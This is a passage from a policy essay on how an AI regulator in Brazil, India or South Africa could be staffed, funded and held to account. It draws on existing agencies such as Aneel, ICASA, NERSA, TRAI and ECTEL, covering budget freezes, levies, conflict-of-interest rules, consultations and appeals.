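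An AI regulator should hire a few people every year, which would also bring in people who have recently studied the technology. A law could let the regulator refill any funded post without asking a ministry, and require it to publish an estimate of its staffing needs every two or three years. In February 2026, Brazil created posts for its data protection agency, ANPD, by converting old ones, but new posts help only if they are filled. Congresso em Foco's *Falta de pessoal na ANM preocupa TCU e mobiliza comissão de aprovados* (2025) reports that Brazil's mining agency, ANM, had more than 2,000 posts in law and had filled about 30 percent of them.

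### Officials on loan

A regulator that opens next year can't wait for an examination, but it can borrow staff almost immediately. Some of them will know things outsiders don't, such as how a welfare ministry buys software and who signs the contracts. Borrowing can also help an established agency. ANA's staff grew by 24 percent partly because people moved there from other public bodies.

Indian regulators have relied on secondment, known there as deputation, from the start. Maharashtra's electricity commission, MERC, opened in 1999 with both direct recruits and officials on deputation, according to its *Statement of Reasons* (2024). Officials on deputation can also hold senior posts. MERC's *Vacancies* page has advertised the director posts for tariffs, legal affairs and electrical engineering as open to them.

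An official on loan from a ministry expects to return to it, and the ministry will decide her next post and probably her promotion. Kessides and colleagues describe a common bias in newly opened industries, where the regulator takes its staff from the state-owned company or the ministry that runs it. Maharashtra's main electricity distributor belongs to the state, so a tariff official on loan from the state government may be judging a company her own employer owns.

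Indian law also gives governments a say over the commissions' permanent staff. Under the Electricity Act, a state commission needs the state government's approval for the number and kinds of staff it employs and for their terms of service, and the central commission needs the central government's approval. MERC issued its regulations on these matters in 2007, amended them in 2011 and replaced them in 2024.

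Vacancies can be harmful when a big decision is due. The Week's *DERC functioning without chairman several top posts vacant* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Delhi's electricity commission had no chairman and several other important posts were empty. A chairman appointed in March had retired in July. The city's power distributors, backed by a Supreme Court order, were then preparing to recover 270 billion rupees in past dues. This example covers only senior posts in one commission, and the situation among the commissions' ordinary staff may be better or worse.

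An AI regulator could safely use officials seconded from ministries if it limited the home ministry's hold over them. The regulator would choose the officials and write their appraisals, and the ministry couldn't recall them in the middle of an investigation. They would never work on cases about their home ministry. The best safeguard would be a right to transfer permanently after, say, two years, because officials who don't have to return have much less reason to please their old ministry. The regulator should also set a date by which seconded staff must fall below a fixed share of the total, or the temporary arrangement will last for decades.

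### Contracts that end

Fixed-term contracts let a regulator pay more for scarce skills and replace people whose knowledge is out of date. South Africa's communications regulator, ICASA, uses them for its executives. Its *Executive* vacancy notice offers the head of corporate services a five-year contract at 2.27 million rand a year, about twice the average cost of an ICASA employee in 2024/25.

The drawback of fixed-term contracts is that staff have to look for their next job. In the earlier example, the official tempted by a company post could stay in her job at 30,000 a month, and leniency was worth 720,000 to her. If her contract is about to end and the best job she can expect outside the industry pays 20,000, the company's 90,000 is 70,000 more than her alternative, so leniency is worth 0.2 × 70,000 × 60 = 840,000. Higher pay during the contract doesn't change this sum, although it gives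 her more to lose if someone exposes her before the contract ends.

A single, fairly long contract would at least spare a specialist the pressure of hoping for renewal. She could then compete for a permanent post on the same terms as anyone else. The regulator should also stagger contracts so that they end in different years, and pair each specialist with a permanent colleague, so that it doesn't lose all the specialists' knowledge at once.

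South Africa's figures suggest that contracts wouldn't solve the more basic problem of funding posts. ICASA's *Annual Report 2024/25* presents a vacancy rate of 5.5 percent as a success. ICASA had 471 approved posts but had money for only 366 and had filled 340. The official rate divides the 26 funded vacancies by all 471 approved posts. Dividing them by the 366 funded posts gives 7.1 percent, just above ICASA's ceiling of 7. Counting every unfilled approved post gives 28 percent, almost the same as the rate at Brazil's agencies.

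The shortage is worse among experts. ICASA's approved structure has 175 posts for qualified professionals, of which 73 (42 percent) were empty, nearly all because they had no funding. Engineering and technology accounted for 5 percent of staff costs, less than half the share of human resources, although other divisions may employ engineers too.

ICASA seems to retain staff fairly well. Turnover was 7.4 percent, and 14 of the 25 departures were resignations. But the number of staff who received training fell from 308 to 128 in a year, which ICASA blames on changes to procurement. Several years of such low training would be a serious problem for an AI regulator.

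### What outsiders can do

A small regulator would need fewer expert staff if accredited auditors took on routine checks. Suppose, to use invented figures, that companies put 500 high-risk systems into use each year and that auditing each one takes two people a month. Auditing them all would occupy about 83 full-time staff. If accredited auditors did this work, the regulator would need only about four people to recheck a random 5 percent. But an auditor that the company chooses and pays has a good reason to be lenient. The regulator should therefore assign the auditor, collect the fee from the company and pass it on, and publish how often its rechecks differ from the original audits.

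Universities can develop tests and train inspectors, and they usually charge less than consultancies. But academics work to their own timetable, and some depend on AI companies for grants or computing power. Expert panels suit disputed questions, such as whether a hospital system's error rate is avoidable with current methods. They are poorly suited to running investigations because their members have other jobs.

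AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models, could help regulators assess models from abroad. The same model may be sold in Brazil, India and South Africa, so the three countries' regulators needn't each test whether it gives dangerous advice. However, an institute's tests would reveal little about how a particular bank uses the model, and institutes often rely on developers for early access. Regulators can also share knowledge without sharing staff. Berg and Phillips describe regional networks through which utility regulators have exchanged experience and expertise across borders.

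### A regulator shared by five islands

The most ambitious way for countries to pool experts is to share a regulator. In May 2000, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines signed a treaty creating the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL). The World Bank's *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL)* describes the authority's three parts: a council of telecoms ministers, a regional directorate, and a national commission in each country that processes applications and advises its minister on licences.

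The islands share experts through the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL), but it is not an independent regulator because they kept most of their power. Under the amended text in Attorney General's Chambers of Saint Lucia's *Treaty Establishing the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority* (2023), ECTEL manages the radio spectrum and reviews applications for major licences, but it can only make recommendations on most other matters. Its board must follow the ministers' decisions. The ministers also approve its budget and appoint its managing director for a renewable three-year term. Each board member is appointed by a single minister and serves for one year.

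ECTEL's rules for service quality show how slow regional regulation can be. ECTEL consulted on a draft in 2005 and again in 2006, then adopted the rules in 2007. Each country still had to enact them, which Saint Lucia did in 2007, Dominica and St Kitts and Nevis in 2008, and Grenada in 2009, according to the Digital Regulation Platform's *The ECTEL experience of quality of service regulation* (2020). The four years between the first consultation and Grenada's enactment might be tolerable for rules on telephone faults, but an AI rule could be obsolete by then.

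The national commissions still need their own capable staff. When ECTEL proposed a framework for assessing the effects of new rules, St Vincent's commission, NTRC SVG, said that small island regulators have limited resources and that the costs of training staff and updating documents would recur. It also asked whether the framework would be mandatory.

Even so, ECTEL seems to have been useful. ICT Pulse (2015), a Caribbean technology site, wrote that companies, governments and other regulators thought highly of ECTEL, but that nobody had successfully replicated its model elsewhere.

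Kessides and colleagues expected shared regulation to make capture harder, because a single government or company would have less influence over a regional body. The Eastern Caribbean treaty partly supports this, since no country can amend it alone, although any of them can leave on 12 months' notice.

Brazil and India have enough engineers and lawyers to staff their own regulators if they choose to pay them. Kessides and colleagues thought some large developing countries could do this, and saw the strongest case for sharing a regulator among small, poor ones. For the larger countries, a jointly funded laboratory for testing models would give them much of the benefit of sharing without any loss of legal power. South Africa's smaller neighbours might gain more from a fully shared regulator, provided its rulings took effect without five parliaments having to act.

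### Declaring interests

Under ECTEL's treaty, a board member with a direct or indirect interest in a matter must disclose it as soon as practicable and may not take part in the discussion or vote. Ministers on the council only have to disclose their interest. The managing director may not hold any interest in a telecoms company, broadcaster or equipment supplier in the member states, but the treaty doesn't list breaking this ban among the grounds for dismissal.

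AI panels need a stricter version of the board's rule, because an expert's ties to a company often take forms other than ownership. Besides shares and consultancy fees, experts should declare research grants, free computing power, special access to models and any talks about a job from perhaps the previous three years. They should update the list before each case. The regulator's ethics officer, not the expert, should decide whether a tie matters, and the regulator should publish both the declaration and the decision.

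An expert with a tie to the company under review, or to a close competitor, should leave the case altogether. She could still submit evidence in public like anyone else, so the regulator wouldn't lose what she knows. For a year or two after a case, experts shouldn't accept money from the company they assessed. An expert who breaks these rules should lose her fee and her place on the panel, and a colleague without ties should redo her work.

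Strict conflict-of-interest rules will sometimes exclude most of the people who understand a system, especially where a few companies fund much of the country's AI research. The regulator could then recruit from abroad, though foreign experts may have the same ties. If it still finds nobody, it could accept someone with a minor conflict, publish the reason and have a second expert check the work. Allowing exceptions on these terms is better than having a ban so broad that officials quietly ignore it.

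## Paying for the regulator

A regulator needs money for staff, inspections and expert panels, so whoever controls its budget can weaken it without changing its legal powers. ICASA, South Africa's communications regulator, couldn't afford to fill many of its approved posts in 2024/25. In Brazil, electricity customers pay a levy to fund the electricity regulator, Aneel. The levy raises several times what Aneel spends, but the agency still runs short of money.

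### Where the money can come from

A regulator can get its money from an annual appropriation voted by parliament, a regulatory levy, licence fees, fines, grants from foreign donors, or a mix of these.

| Source | Who can cut it | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Finance ministry, parliament, then the finance ministry again through a spending freeze | Staying on good terms with ministers |
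| Levy on companies | Whoever sets the rate; the finance ministry too, if the money passes through the treasury | Wanting the industry to grow |
| Licence fees | Companies that leave the market; the ministry, if it collects the fees | Keeping large licensees happy |
| Fines | Courts on appeal; companies, by obeying the law | Chasing breaches that pay well |
| Donor grants | The donor, when the project ends | Choosing work that donors like |

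A regulator funded by appropriation must ask for money every year from a government whose departments it may have criticised. But this also lets parliament regularly ask what the money achieved, and a regulator with its own income can more easily avoid that scrutiny. Donor grants suit one-off costs, such as equipping a laboratory, but they are a bad way to pay salaries because the regulator's work continues after the grant ends.

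A regulator that relied on fines alone would run out of money if companies started obeying the law. Fines are still appealing because wrongdoers pay them, and they can raise a lot. Costa (2025), Aneel's acting head, reported in *Restrição Orçamentária ANEEL* that fines brought in R$567 million in 2024, more than the R$404 million ceiling that the government proposed for all of Aneel's spending in 2026.

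A regulator that keeps the fines it collects would also have a reason to let problems grow. Suppose an AI regulator learns in March that a bank's loan software is probably discriminating. A warning would fix the software within weeks but earn the regulator nothing. If it waits until December, thousands more people will have lost loans, and the regulator might collect a fine of R$5 million. Few officials would wait deliberately, but a regulator with salaries to pay could easily start to neglect warnings and advice. Fines should therefore go to the treasury or to the victims. Yet *Autonomia Financeira das Agências Reguladoras dos Setores de Infraestrutura no Brasil* (2016), a paper from FGV/CERI, a Brazilian university's regulation centre, lists fines as a funding source for Brazil's water transport regulator, Antaq.

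### Where Aneel's levy goes

Aneel's levy raised R$1.25 billion in 2024. Customers pay it through their electricity bills, and the money goes into the Treasury's single account, where Aneel can't spend it without the government's permission.

Aneel, Brazil's electricity regulator, gets permission to spend in stages. The federal budget office sets its ceiling for the coming year, and Congress then votes on the budget. During the year, the government checks its finances every two months. If income looks too low to meet its fiscal target, it has 30 days to restrict spending. Money that isn't cut may still arrive late. The constitution guarantees monthly instalments to Brazil's courts, legislature and public prosecutors, but not to agencies such as Aneel.

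By law, the size of such a levy must be related to the cost of supervision, and the government may spend the money only on supervision. FGV/CERI explain that a freeze doesn't break this rule, because the government can hold the money back as long as it eventually spends it on supervision, even in a later year. The levy counts as government income, so leaving it unspent improves the year's fiscal balance. The finance ministry therefore has a reason to collect the levy in full and release it slowly.

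In 2012 Congress voted to return any part of the levy the government had not spent by the end of the year. The president vetoed the clause, arguing that a refund would take money away from inspections.

Aneel's budget request for 2026 shows how little of the levy reaches it:

| R$ million, 2026 | Aneel's request | Proposed ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 265.5 | 252.3 |
| Staff benefits | 11.2 | 10.6 |
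| Everything else | 256.5 | 141.6 |
| Total | 533.2 | 404.5 |

Costa expected the levy to raise R$1,441 million that year, so the ceiling would have given Aneel 28 percent of the revenue. The ceiling was 5 percent below the request for pay but 45 percent below the request for everything else, including inspections and computers.

FGV/CERI found that the levies for Brazil's electricity regulator, Aneel, and its telecoms regulator, Anatel, had brought in far more than the two agencies received in every year since 2002. Either levy would have covered its agency's essential work if the agency had controlled the money. An industry levy can raise enough to fund a regulator, but it doesn't secure the regulator's budget unless the law also lets the regulator spend the money.

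### The freezes of 2025 and 2026

Aneel's 2025 budget, apparently excluding pay, was R$155 million in May. By June the government had cut it to about R$116 million, roughly what Aneel had in 2016. In an earlier version of her presentation, from July, Costa warned of drastically fewer inspections, especially in-person ones. Aneel had suspended its consumer helpline, was closing its headquarters at 2 p.m., and was sending less money to the 11 state agencies that work on its behalf.

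The government returned R$31 million in July, which brought the budget back to R$147 million, only 5 percent below its May level. But in early August Costa still reported a target of 381 inspections for the year, down 46 percent from 710. Aneel may have raised the target later, but a cut can apparently disrupt a year's inspections even if most of the money soon comes back.

The next freeze came on 29 May 2026. Marcos Rogério, chair of the Senate's infrastructure committee, said at a hearing that it covered about 18 percent of the federal agencies' spending limits, or roughly R$300 million (Senado Federal, *12ª Reunião da Comissão de Serviços de Infraestrutura*, 2026). Correio Braziliense's *Corte pressiona agências e ameaça fiscalização* (2026) reported that Aneel's share was R$34.3 million and that the land transport agency, ANTT, had about R$57 million frozen. The aviation agency, Anac,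 lost R$24 million and expected to carry out about 40 percent fewer inspections.

A freeze of a given size does more harm later in the year, when an agency has less money left. By the end of May, an agency that spends evenly has used five-twelfths of its annual budget, so a freeze of 18 percent of the year's money takes 31 percent of what remains. The freeze took 40 percent of the discretionary money that the water agency, ANA, had for June to December. Its interim head told the hearing that from September ANA would have to stop running a network of more than 4,500 stations that monitor rivers and rainfall, including for flood warnings.

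Agencies have an obvious interest in making cuts sound frightening, and forecasts like this one are weaker evidence than Aneel's reduced inspection target.

### Austerity or interference?

In *Incredibly Committed?*, Cunha and Silva (2024) find from 22 years of budget data that the financial autonomy of Brazil's agencies became steadily better established, but that fiscal austerity has endangered this progress since 2016. They disagree with the many writers who think that governments have persistently undermined the agencies' autonomy.

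This finding is compatible with the fall in real spending that FGV researchers found, because their figures start in 2015. It is harder to reconcile with the earlier FGV/CERI paper, which found that the government froze money at every federal infrastructure agency except ANTT between 2006 and 2014. Both findings could be right, since an agency's budget can grow over a decade even if the government withholds part of it each year.

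If Cunha and Silva are right, the finance ministry's shortage of money has recently been a greater threat to the agencies than ministers who want to punish them. The 2026 freeze supports this view, because the government applied roughly the same percentage to every agency, whether or not it had displeased ministers.

The help that follows a freeze is more selective. ANTT's head, Guilherme Sampaio, told the June hearing that transport ministers had repeatedly cut their own ministry's budget since 2023 to give his agency money. Members of Congress had also topped up the agencies' funding through budget amendments. Sampaio thanked them all and said that the agencies had full freedom in their decisions and lacked only financial autonomy, which may well be true of ANTT. But an agency that needs a minister's generosity most years has a reason not to offend him. An AI regulator would be in an awkward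 position if it had to ask a ministry for money while investigating that ministry's fraud-detection software.

Brazil's agencies also have allies in the industries they regulate. In June 2026, agency staff and regulated companies jointly asked federal prosecutors to act against the budget freeze (Jornal de Brasília, *Servidores e regulados acionam MPF contra bloqueio de orçamento das agências reguladoras*, 2026). In July, the prosecutors opened a procedure to examine its effects (Bonin, *MPF investiga impacto de corte de verbas imposto pelo governo Lula*, 2026). A company that has invested in a 30-year road concession needs a working regulator to settle disputes and approve tolls. But most AI companies would lose little if their regulator ran out of money in June, and some would welcome it.

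### The audit court's order

In February 2026, Brazil's federal audit court, TCU, ordered the president's chief-of-staff office to produce a plan within 180 days to make regulatory agencies' financial autonomy effective. The order came in case TC 022.280/2024-3, which grew out of the court's audit of four agencies. It names 12 agencies, including ANPD, the proposed coordinator of AI regulation. The plan must comply with existing fiscal law, so it cannot exempt the agencies from budget rules.

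The draft ruling also requires budget officials, until the government presents the plan, to show that any offer below an agency's request covers its essential running costs and inspections. The court recommended earlier notice of budget ceilings and cited Anatel as a model. A 2017 ruling had already given Anatel more predictable funding for essential work such as inspections.

The interim rule helps agencies by shifting the burden of proof to the government, since agencies normally have to prove that a cut will hurt. But it covers only the ceilings in the draft annual budget, although Marcos Rogério told the hearing that the court had required justification for freezes too. The ruling didn't prevent a freeze three months later. The rule also lapses as soon as the government presents a plan, even a poor one.

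The plan was due around August 2026, counting from February. In June, Sampaio said talks with budget officials about a permanent solution were still under way. It is unclear whether the government has since delivered the plan.

### A bill to stop the freezes

Congress tried to change the law itself by putting a clause protecting the agencies' core work into the 2026 budget guidelines, but the government vetoed the clause. In a more lasting attempt, *Projeto de Lei Complementar n° 73, de 2025* (PLP 73/2025; Oliveira, 2025) proposed amending Brazil's fiscal responsibility law to exempt the agencies' spending from freezes. *Parecer na Indicação nº 044/2025* (Castro Junior, 2025), an opinion for a lawyers' institute, explains that the original exemption applied only to spending funded from an agency's own income, levies or dedicated funds. That would have suited Aneel but done little for ANPD,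 which has no levy.

Marcos Rogério, who was also steering the bill through the committee, removed this condition because many agencies have little income of their own. He also rejected a version limited to core activities, which would have led to arguments over whether, for example, an inspector's computer counted. The Senate passed the broader bill by 51 votes to 17 on 16 June 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Aprovado projeto que impede bloqueio de gastos de agências reguladoras* (2026). The bill covers any spending by 12 agencies, including ANPD, but still needed the lower house's approval.

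Senator Soraya Thronicke told the committee that the finance ministry objects to exempting the agencies because freezes are one of its main tools for meeting fiscal targets and each exemption makes the budget more rigid. But the agencies accounted for only about R$300 million of the R$22.1 billion frozen across the government, or 1.4 percent. (The Senate's report of the vote mentions R$1.6 billion, but that is probably the agencies' total spending limit, since 18 percent of it is about R$290 million.) The ministry's better argument is that an exemption would set a precedent, since universities and environmental inspectors could make the same case for protection.

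More seriously, the bill wouldn't stop the government from setting a low budget in the first place. If the R$34.3 million frozen at Aneel was 18 percent of its discretionary budget for 2026, that budget was about R$190 million. Aneel had asked for R$256 million, so it would have lost about twice as much before the year began as it lost in the freeze. A finance ministry that could no longer freeze the agencies' money might also offer them less from the start. The bill would work much better alongside a permanent version of the audit court's interim rule.

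### South Africa and India

South Africa and India use several of the same models, and in each case the government controls at least one important step.

| Regulator | Main source of money | Who controls the amount |
|---|---|---|
| ICASA (South African communications) | Parliament's annual vote | Treasury, communications ministry and Parliament |
| NERSA (South African energy) | Levies on electricity, piped gas and petroleum pipelines | Ministers, who must approve the levies |
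| TRAI (Indian telecoms) | Grant from the central government | Central government |
| India's electricity commissions | Government grants, plus fees from licensees and applicants | Central or state government, which decides the grant and makes rules on using the money |

ICASA collects licence fees but has to pass them on to the state's general revenue fund, so licensing more companies doesn't give it more money to hire engineers. This removes any temptation to sell licences to increase its budget, but it also leaves posts unfunded.

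Levies give NERSA, South Africa's energy regulator, a steadier income than an annual budget vote would. But Eskom still generates most of the country's electricity, so much of the levy money presumably comes through the company that NERSA most needs to control. The law requires Eskom to pay the levy, which limits its power to threaten NERSA by withholding the money. NERSA can't easily save for a bad year, because finance law prevents it from building up surpluses without the Treasury's consent.

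In India, telephone companies pay their licence fees to the government's telecoms department, and the telecoms regulator, TRAI, gets a grant from the same government. The department was TRAI's main opponent in the disputes of the late 1990s. The electricity commissions are a little better placed because the law lets them put fees into their own funds. But state governments can limit how the commissions use the money, and they own many of the distributors whose tariffs the commissions set.

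### Who would pay for an AI regulator?

Suppose Brazil hired 200 AI specialists at the agencies' entry salary of R$17,726 a month. Brazilian employees receive 13 monthly payments each year, so the salaries would cost about R$46 million a year (17,726 × 13 × 200). Suppose social charges and benefits raise this to R$60 million, and computing, testing and everything else cost another R$40 million. Apart from the salary, these figures and those that follow are illustrative.

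The R$100 million total is only 8 percent of what Aneel's levy raised in 2024. It is difficult to decide whom to charge, because AI companies hold no licence they would lose for not paying.

A levy of 0.5 percent on AI revenue would raise R$100 million if companies declared R$20 billion of it. But a firm that adds a chatbot to its accounting software can say that customers are paying for the accounting, and a bank that builds its own loan software has no AI revenue at all. If companies relabeled three-quarters of the R$20 billion, the rate would have to rise to 2 percent to raise the same amount, and start-ups that sell only AI could not avoid paying it. Foreign developers without a Brazilian office would be the hardest to bill, and a levy that fell mainly on American companies could start a trade dispute.

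Charging the users of high-risk systems would reach banks and hospitals, which can't move abroad. Ten thousand registered systems at R$10,000 each would raise the full R$100 million. However, the fee would discourage registration, and a regulator that issues no licences needs the register to know whom it regulates. If half the users didn't register, or classified their systems as low-risk, the fee for the rest would have to double, which would drive away more of them. The regulator would also have an incentive to collect more fees by classifying low-risk systems, such as a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours, as high-risk. A flat fee would also cost a rural clinic as much as a national bank.

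Computing is the easiest of the three to measure, because data centres are large and have electricity meters. A charge of R$200,000 per megawatt on 500 megawatts of capacity would raise R$100 million. But computing power is a poor guide to harm, since a discriminatory hiring filter may run on a single laptop and a large weather model may be harmless. Companies can also serve Brazilian customers from data centres abroad, so the levy would miss much of the AI that Brazilians use and discourage investment that the government wants.

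General taxation is probably the least bad way to pay for the regulator's core work, because the public as a whole benefits and some of the systems that most need inspecting belong to ministries. But tax money would expose the regulator to the kind of cuts Aneel has suffered, so the statute would need to set its budget for several years at a time and guarantee monthly instalments, as FGV/CERI proposed for the existing agencies. Companies could still pay for some specific work, such as retesting their systems after a failed test.

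Existing levies could pay for some of sector regulators' work. Aneel's expected levy for 2026 exceeded its proposed ceiling by just over R$1 billion, ten times the AI regulator's budget in this example. The government could lawfully use part of this excess to hire people to inspect the AI that helps run the power grid, but not to inspect hiring software.

An AI regulator would need protection from budget freezes even more than most agencies do, because so much of its work depends on computing and tests. Pay is largely safe from freezes, so an 18 percent freeze would take R$7.2 million from the R$40 million budgeted for other expenses. If the freeze came at the end of May, when five-twelfths of that R$40 million had been spent, it would take almost a third of what remained. All 200 specialists would keep their salaries, but they would have far less money for testing AI systems until January.

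## Limiting discretion through rules, appeals and audits

A regulator with good staff, enough money and leaders who are secure in their posts can still make bad decisions, and its independence makes them harder for ministers to correct. Other safeguards have to limit what it may decide and let outsiders check how it reached its decisions.

How tight the limits should be depends on the country. Levy and Spiller's five-country comparison found that many kinds of regulatory procedure can work as long as something restrains officials from acting arbitrarily. Britain gave its telecoms regulator a lot of discretion. *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) reports that investment jumped even though Britain had no constitutional protection against misuse of that discretion. But the regulator couldn't change British Telecom's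 licence unless the company agreed or the competition authorities examined the case.

Jamaica's 1988 telephone licence limited discretion by promising the company a return of between 17.5 and 20 percent a year. The company could enforce this promise in court like any other contract. A later book of country studies, *Regulations, institutions, and commitment*, accepts that some countries may need an inflexible system to make their promises believable. With AI, the main drawback of inflexibility would be that the rules soon become outdated as the technology changes.

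Precise rules suit a country whose officials are weak but whose courts work. A judge who knows little about telephones or AI can still tell whether a telephone company earned a 17.5 percent return, or whether an AI developer handed over its test results by 1 March. Deciding whether a regulator used a broad power sensibly is much harder. Courts in Brazil, India and South Africa rule against governments, though often slowly, so a new AI regulator in those countries should probably start with more fixed rules than a British one would need.

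### Letting a regulator earn its powers

The rules can loosen as the regulator improves. *Infrastructure Regulation in Developing Countries*, a 2007 paper by the South African energy specialist Anton Eberhard, describes hybrid and transitional models for doing this. Hybrid models combine a regulator with something that limits or supports it. For example, a contract might fix the tariff formula for five years while the regulator only checks that the company applies it, or outside experts might carry out the tariff review. Transitional models are temporary arrangements for countries that aren't ready for a fully independent regulator.

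The World Bank handbook by Brown, Stern and Bernard Tenenbaum includes a transitional regulator that only advises the minister. To give the advice some force, the regulator publishes it, and a minister who rejects it must explain why in writing. If the minister does not respond by a set deadline, the advice takes effect. An AI regulator could use this arrangement for the government's own systems. If it found that a welfare ministry's fraud-detection software was unreliable, it would publish the finding, and the minister would have to defend the software in public or fix it.

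A minister who makes the final decisions may never want to give up that power, so the statute should set a fixed date for the transition to end. This is safer than making new powers depend on a test of competence, because a government could make the regulator fail the test by denying it staff.

### Procedures, and the ways round them

Procedural checks leave the decision with the regulator but make it harder to decide secretly or without reasons.

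| Check | What it makes harder | How a regulator can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Published drafts | Surprise rules that suit one company | Calling the rule urgent |
| Written reasons | Decisions that nobody can defend | Using stock phrases |
| Impact assessments | Ignoring costs and alternatives | Claiming an exemption |
| Records of meetings with companies | Private bargains | Talking by phone |
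| Open votes | Hiding which directors gave way | Agreeing the result beforehand |
| Deadlines | Burying an awkward case | Missing them, if nothing happens as a result |

Brazil's 2019 law on agencies requires several of these checks. *Propostas para subsidiar a elaboração de norma infralegal sobre procedimentos de participação* (Salinas, 2025) sets out the steps for making a new rule. The agency publishes a draft and allows at least 45 days for comments. It must publish the comments within ten working days of the closing date and its replies within 30 working days of its final decision.

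The duty to reply was needed. Regulação em Números' *Mecanismos de Participação da Agência Nacional de Vigilância Sanitária (Anvisa)* found that the health regulator, Anvisa, published no reply document for 86.4 percent of its consultations and hearings between 2008 and 2019. Anvisa also issued most of its 2018 and 2019 rules without consulting anyone first, usually citing urgency.

Agencies can often avoid a requirement to assess the impact of their rules. *Diagnóstico sobre a participação social da administração pública federal em processos regulatórios* (Salinas, 2025) reports that in the first three years after Brazil regulated impact assessments, federal agencies carried them out for an average of 17.8 percent of their rules. They waived the assessment for 32.1 percent and treated the requirement as inapplicable to the rest. An AI regulator could justify skipping assessments by calling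 almost any rule urgent, because the technology changes so quickly. The law could let it issue urgent rules immediately but have them expire after six months unless it consults on them.

### Who answers consultations?

Most online consultations by Brazilian agencies attract few participants, commonly between one and five. Companies take part most consistently. Salinas reports that regulated companies took part in 88 percent of the aviation agency's consultations, while consumer and public-interest groups together took part in 17 percent.

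*Mecanismos de participação e atuação de grupos de interesse no processo regulatório* (Silva, 2012) covers 233 hearings that the electricity regulator, Aneel, held between 1998 and 2006. Electricity companies sent 73 percent of the written contributions and consumers sent 8 percent. Most of those consumers were businesses, so households accounted for about 2 percent of the total.

In the 118 hearings where Silva could see what Aneel accepted, the agency accepted all or part of 40 percent of the companies' points and 36 percent of the consumers', so it seems to have treated the two groups fairly evenly. But the companies made far more points, so 3,900 of theirs succeeded at least in part, compared with 225 of the consumers'.

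The gap in success rates was wider at the insurance regulator, Susep, which accepted 37 percent of companies' contributions between 2019 and 2023 but 18.3 percent of individuals'. This doesn't prove capture, because companies can pay lawyers and engineers to write their comments, and earlier research cited by Salinas found that the aviation agency gave more weight to whether a comment was technical than to who sent it. In a thesis on more than 20 years of consultations at the telecoms regulator, Anatel, Carneiro found that acceptance also depends on how mature the draft was and how much the topic mattered to particular groups.

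Getting thousands of people to comment on a proposal may not help much. In December 2015 Anvisa, Brazil's health regulator, proposed banning carbofuran, a highly toxic pesticide. The day before the consultation closed, 1,663 people had taken part. Then the television presenter Bela Gil appealed to her Instagram followers, and within 24 hours the total was 13,114. Thousands of them had sent the same short sentence. Anvisa replied only to comments it considered technical, including all those from the pesticide industry. It kept the ban but introduced it more slowly for crops such as coffee and sugar cane. All the requests it wrote into the final text came from companies.

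Facebook's campaign for Free Basics also flooded India's telecom regulator, TRAI, with comments. Most of the roughly 2.4 million it received supported the service, many in Facebook's standard wording, which TRAI complained didn't answer its questions. TRAI was right not to count comments as votes when it ruled against Facebook, but a regulator that ignores all non-technical comments will mostly hear from companies.

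Paying for expert opposition looks more promising. Brazilian electricity distributors must support consumer councils, and in Silva's data Aneel accepted all or part of 52 percent of the councils' points, a higher share than it accepted from the companies. But the councils made only 85 points, so the comparison is rough. India's electricity law lets a commission authorise someone to represent consumers, and Prayas, a research group in Pune, has used its own calculations to challenge tariff proposals in Maharashtra. An AI regulator will need advocates like these. A federal official told Salinas that citizens rarely send comments to ANPD, although it exists to protect their data.

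### India's specialist tribunals

In India, companies and consumers can challenge some regulators' decisions before specialist tribunals. The Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal (TDSAT) hears telecoms cases, and the Appellate Tribunal for Electricity (APTEL) hears appeals against the electricity commissions. Each has legal and technical members, who can re-examine calculations that an ordinary judge might hesitate to question. By law, TDSAT should try to decide appeals within 90 days and APTEL within 180. The losing party can then appeal to the Supreme Court.

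India's Appellate Tribunal for Electricity (APTEL) overturned the approval of Kerala's irregular power contracts. In other cases, this extra layer of appeal has mostly added delay. In 2012, Adani and Tata asked the central electricity commission for more money after Indonesia raised the price of the coal they were importing. The commission granted it. In 2016, APTEL ruled that the commission had used a power it didn't have, but that the companies deserved relief because the price rise was beyond their control. In 2017, five years after the companies' request, the Supreme Court rejected that argument too.

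A dispute over which telephone revenues counted towards licence fees lasted even longer. TDSAT ruled on it in 2006, and the case went to the Supreme Court and back to TDSAT before the Supreme Court sided with the government in 2019. The companies then owed more than 920 billion rupees in fees, interest and penalties. These were among India's biggest regulatory disputes, so ordinary appeals presumably end sooner.

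The tribunals can't strike down a regulator's general rules, which companies have to challenge in the ordinary courts. In 2016 India's Supreme Court cancelled a rule by the telecom regulator, TRAI, that made phone companies pay customers one rupee for each dropped call, up to three a day. One of its reasons was that TRAI hadn't dealt properly with the companies' objections. The court also urged parliament to make regulators consult openly and explain their decisions.

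Specialist tribunals also depend on the government for their members. In 2021 India's Supreme Court rebuked the government for leaving tribunals across the country short of members. A new AI tribunal would have few cases at first, and the government could leave its posts empty too. A small panel of trained judges in an existing court would be a better start.

### The R54 billion mistake

In January 2025, South Africa's energy regulator, NERSA, decided how much revenue the state power company, Eskom, could collect over the next three years. Eskom asked the High Court to review the decision, arguing that mistakes in valuing and depreciating its assets had left it R107 billion short. NERSA admitted an error, and in August 2025 the two sides announced a settlement of R54 billion. To start recovering the money, Eskom would raise prices by 8.76 percent in 2026 instead of 5.36 percent, and by 8.83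 percent in 2027 instead of 6.19 percent.

NERSA corrected its mistake under threat of a court case, but a court can sometimes correct a regulator's mistake itself. In 2020 the High Court found that NERSA had unlawfully deducted R69 billion of government support from Eskom's allowed revenue, and ordered NERSA to add it back. Both mistakes involved money that Eskom could recover through later bills.

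Judges can't supply the competence that would have prevented the mistake, though, and South African courts usually send a flawed decision back to the body that made it. Courts are also poorly placed to judge a settlement, because when the regulator and the company agree on R54 billion, nobody in the case argues that customers should pay less unless an outside group joins. A regulator that settles a case about prices should therefore publish its new calculation and take comments before customers start paying the new price.

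### When an auditor checks the regulator

Unlike courts, auditors can request an agency's files without waiting for someone to sue. In April 2026 Brazil's federal audit court, TCU, ruled on how the electricity regulator, Aneel, had checked the outage figures of Enel's distribution company in Rio de Janeiro state. A state legislator had complained that Enel was manipulating the figures.

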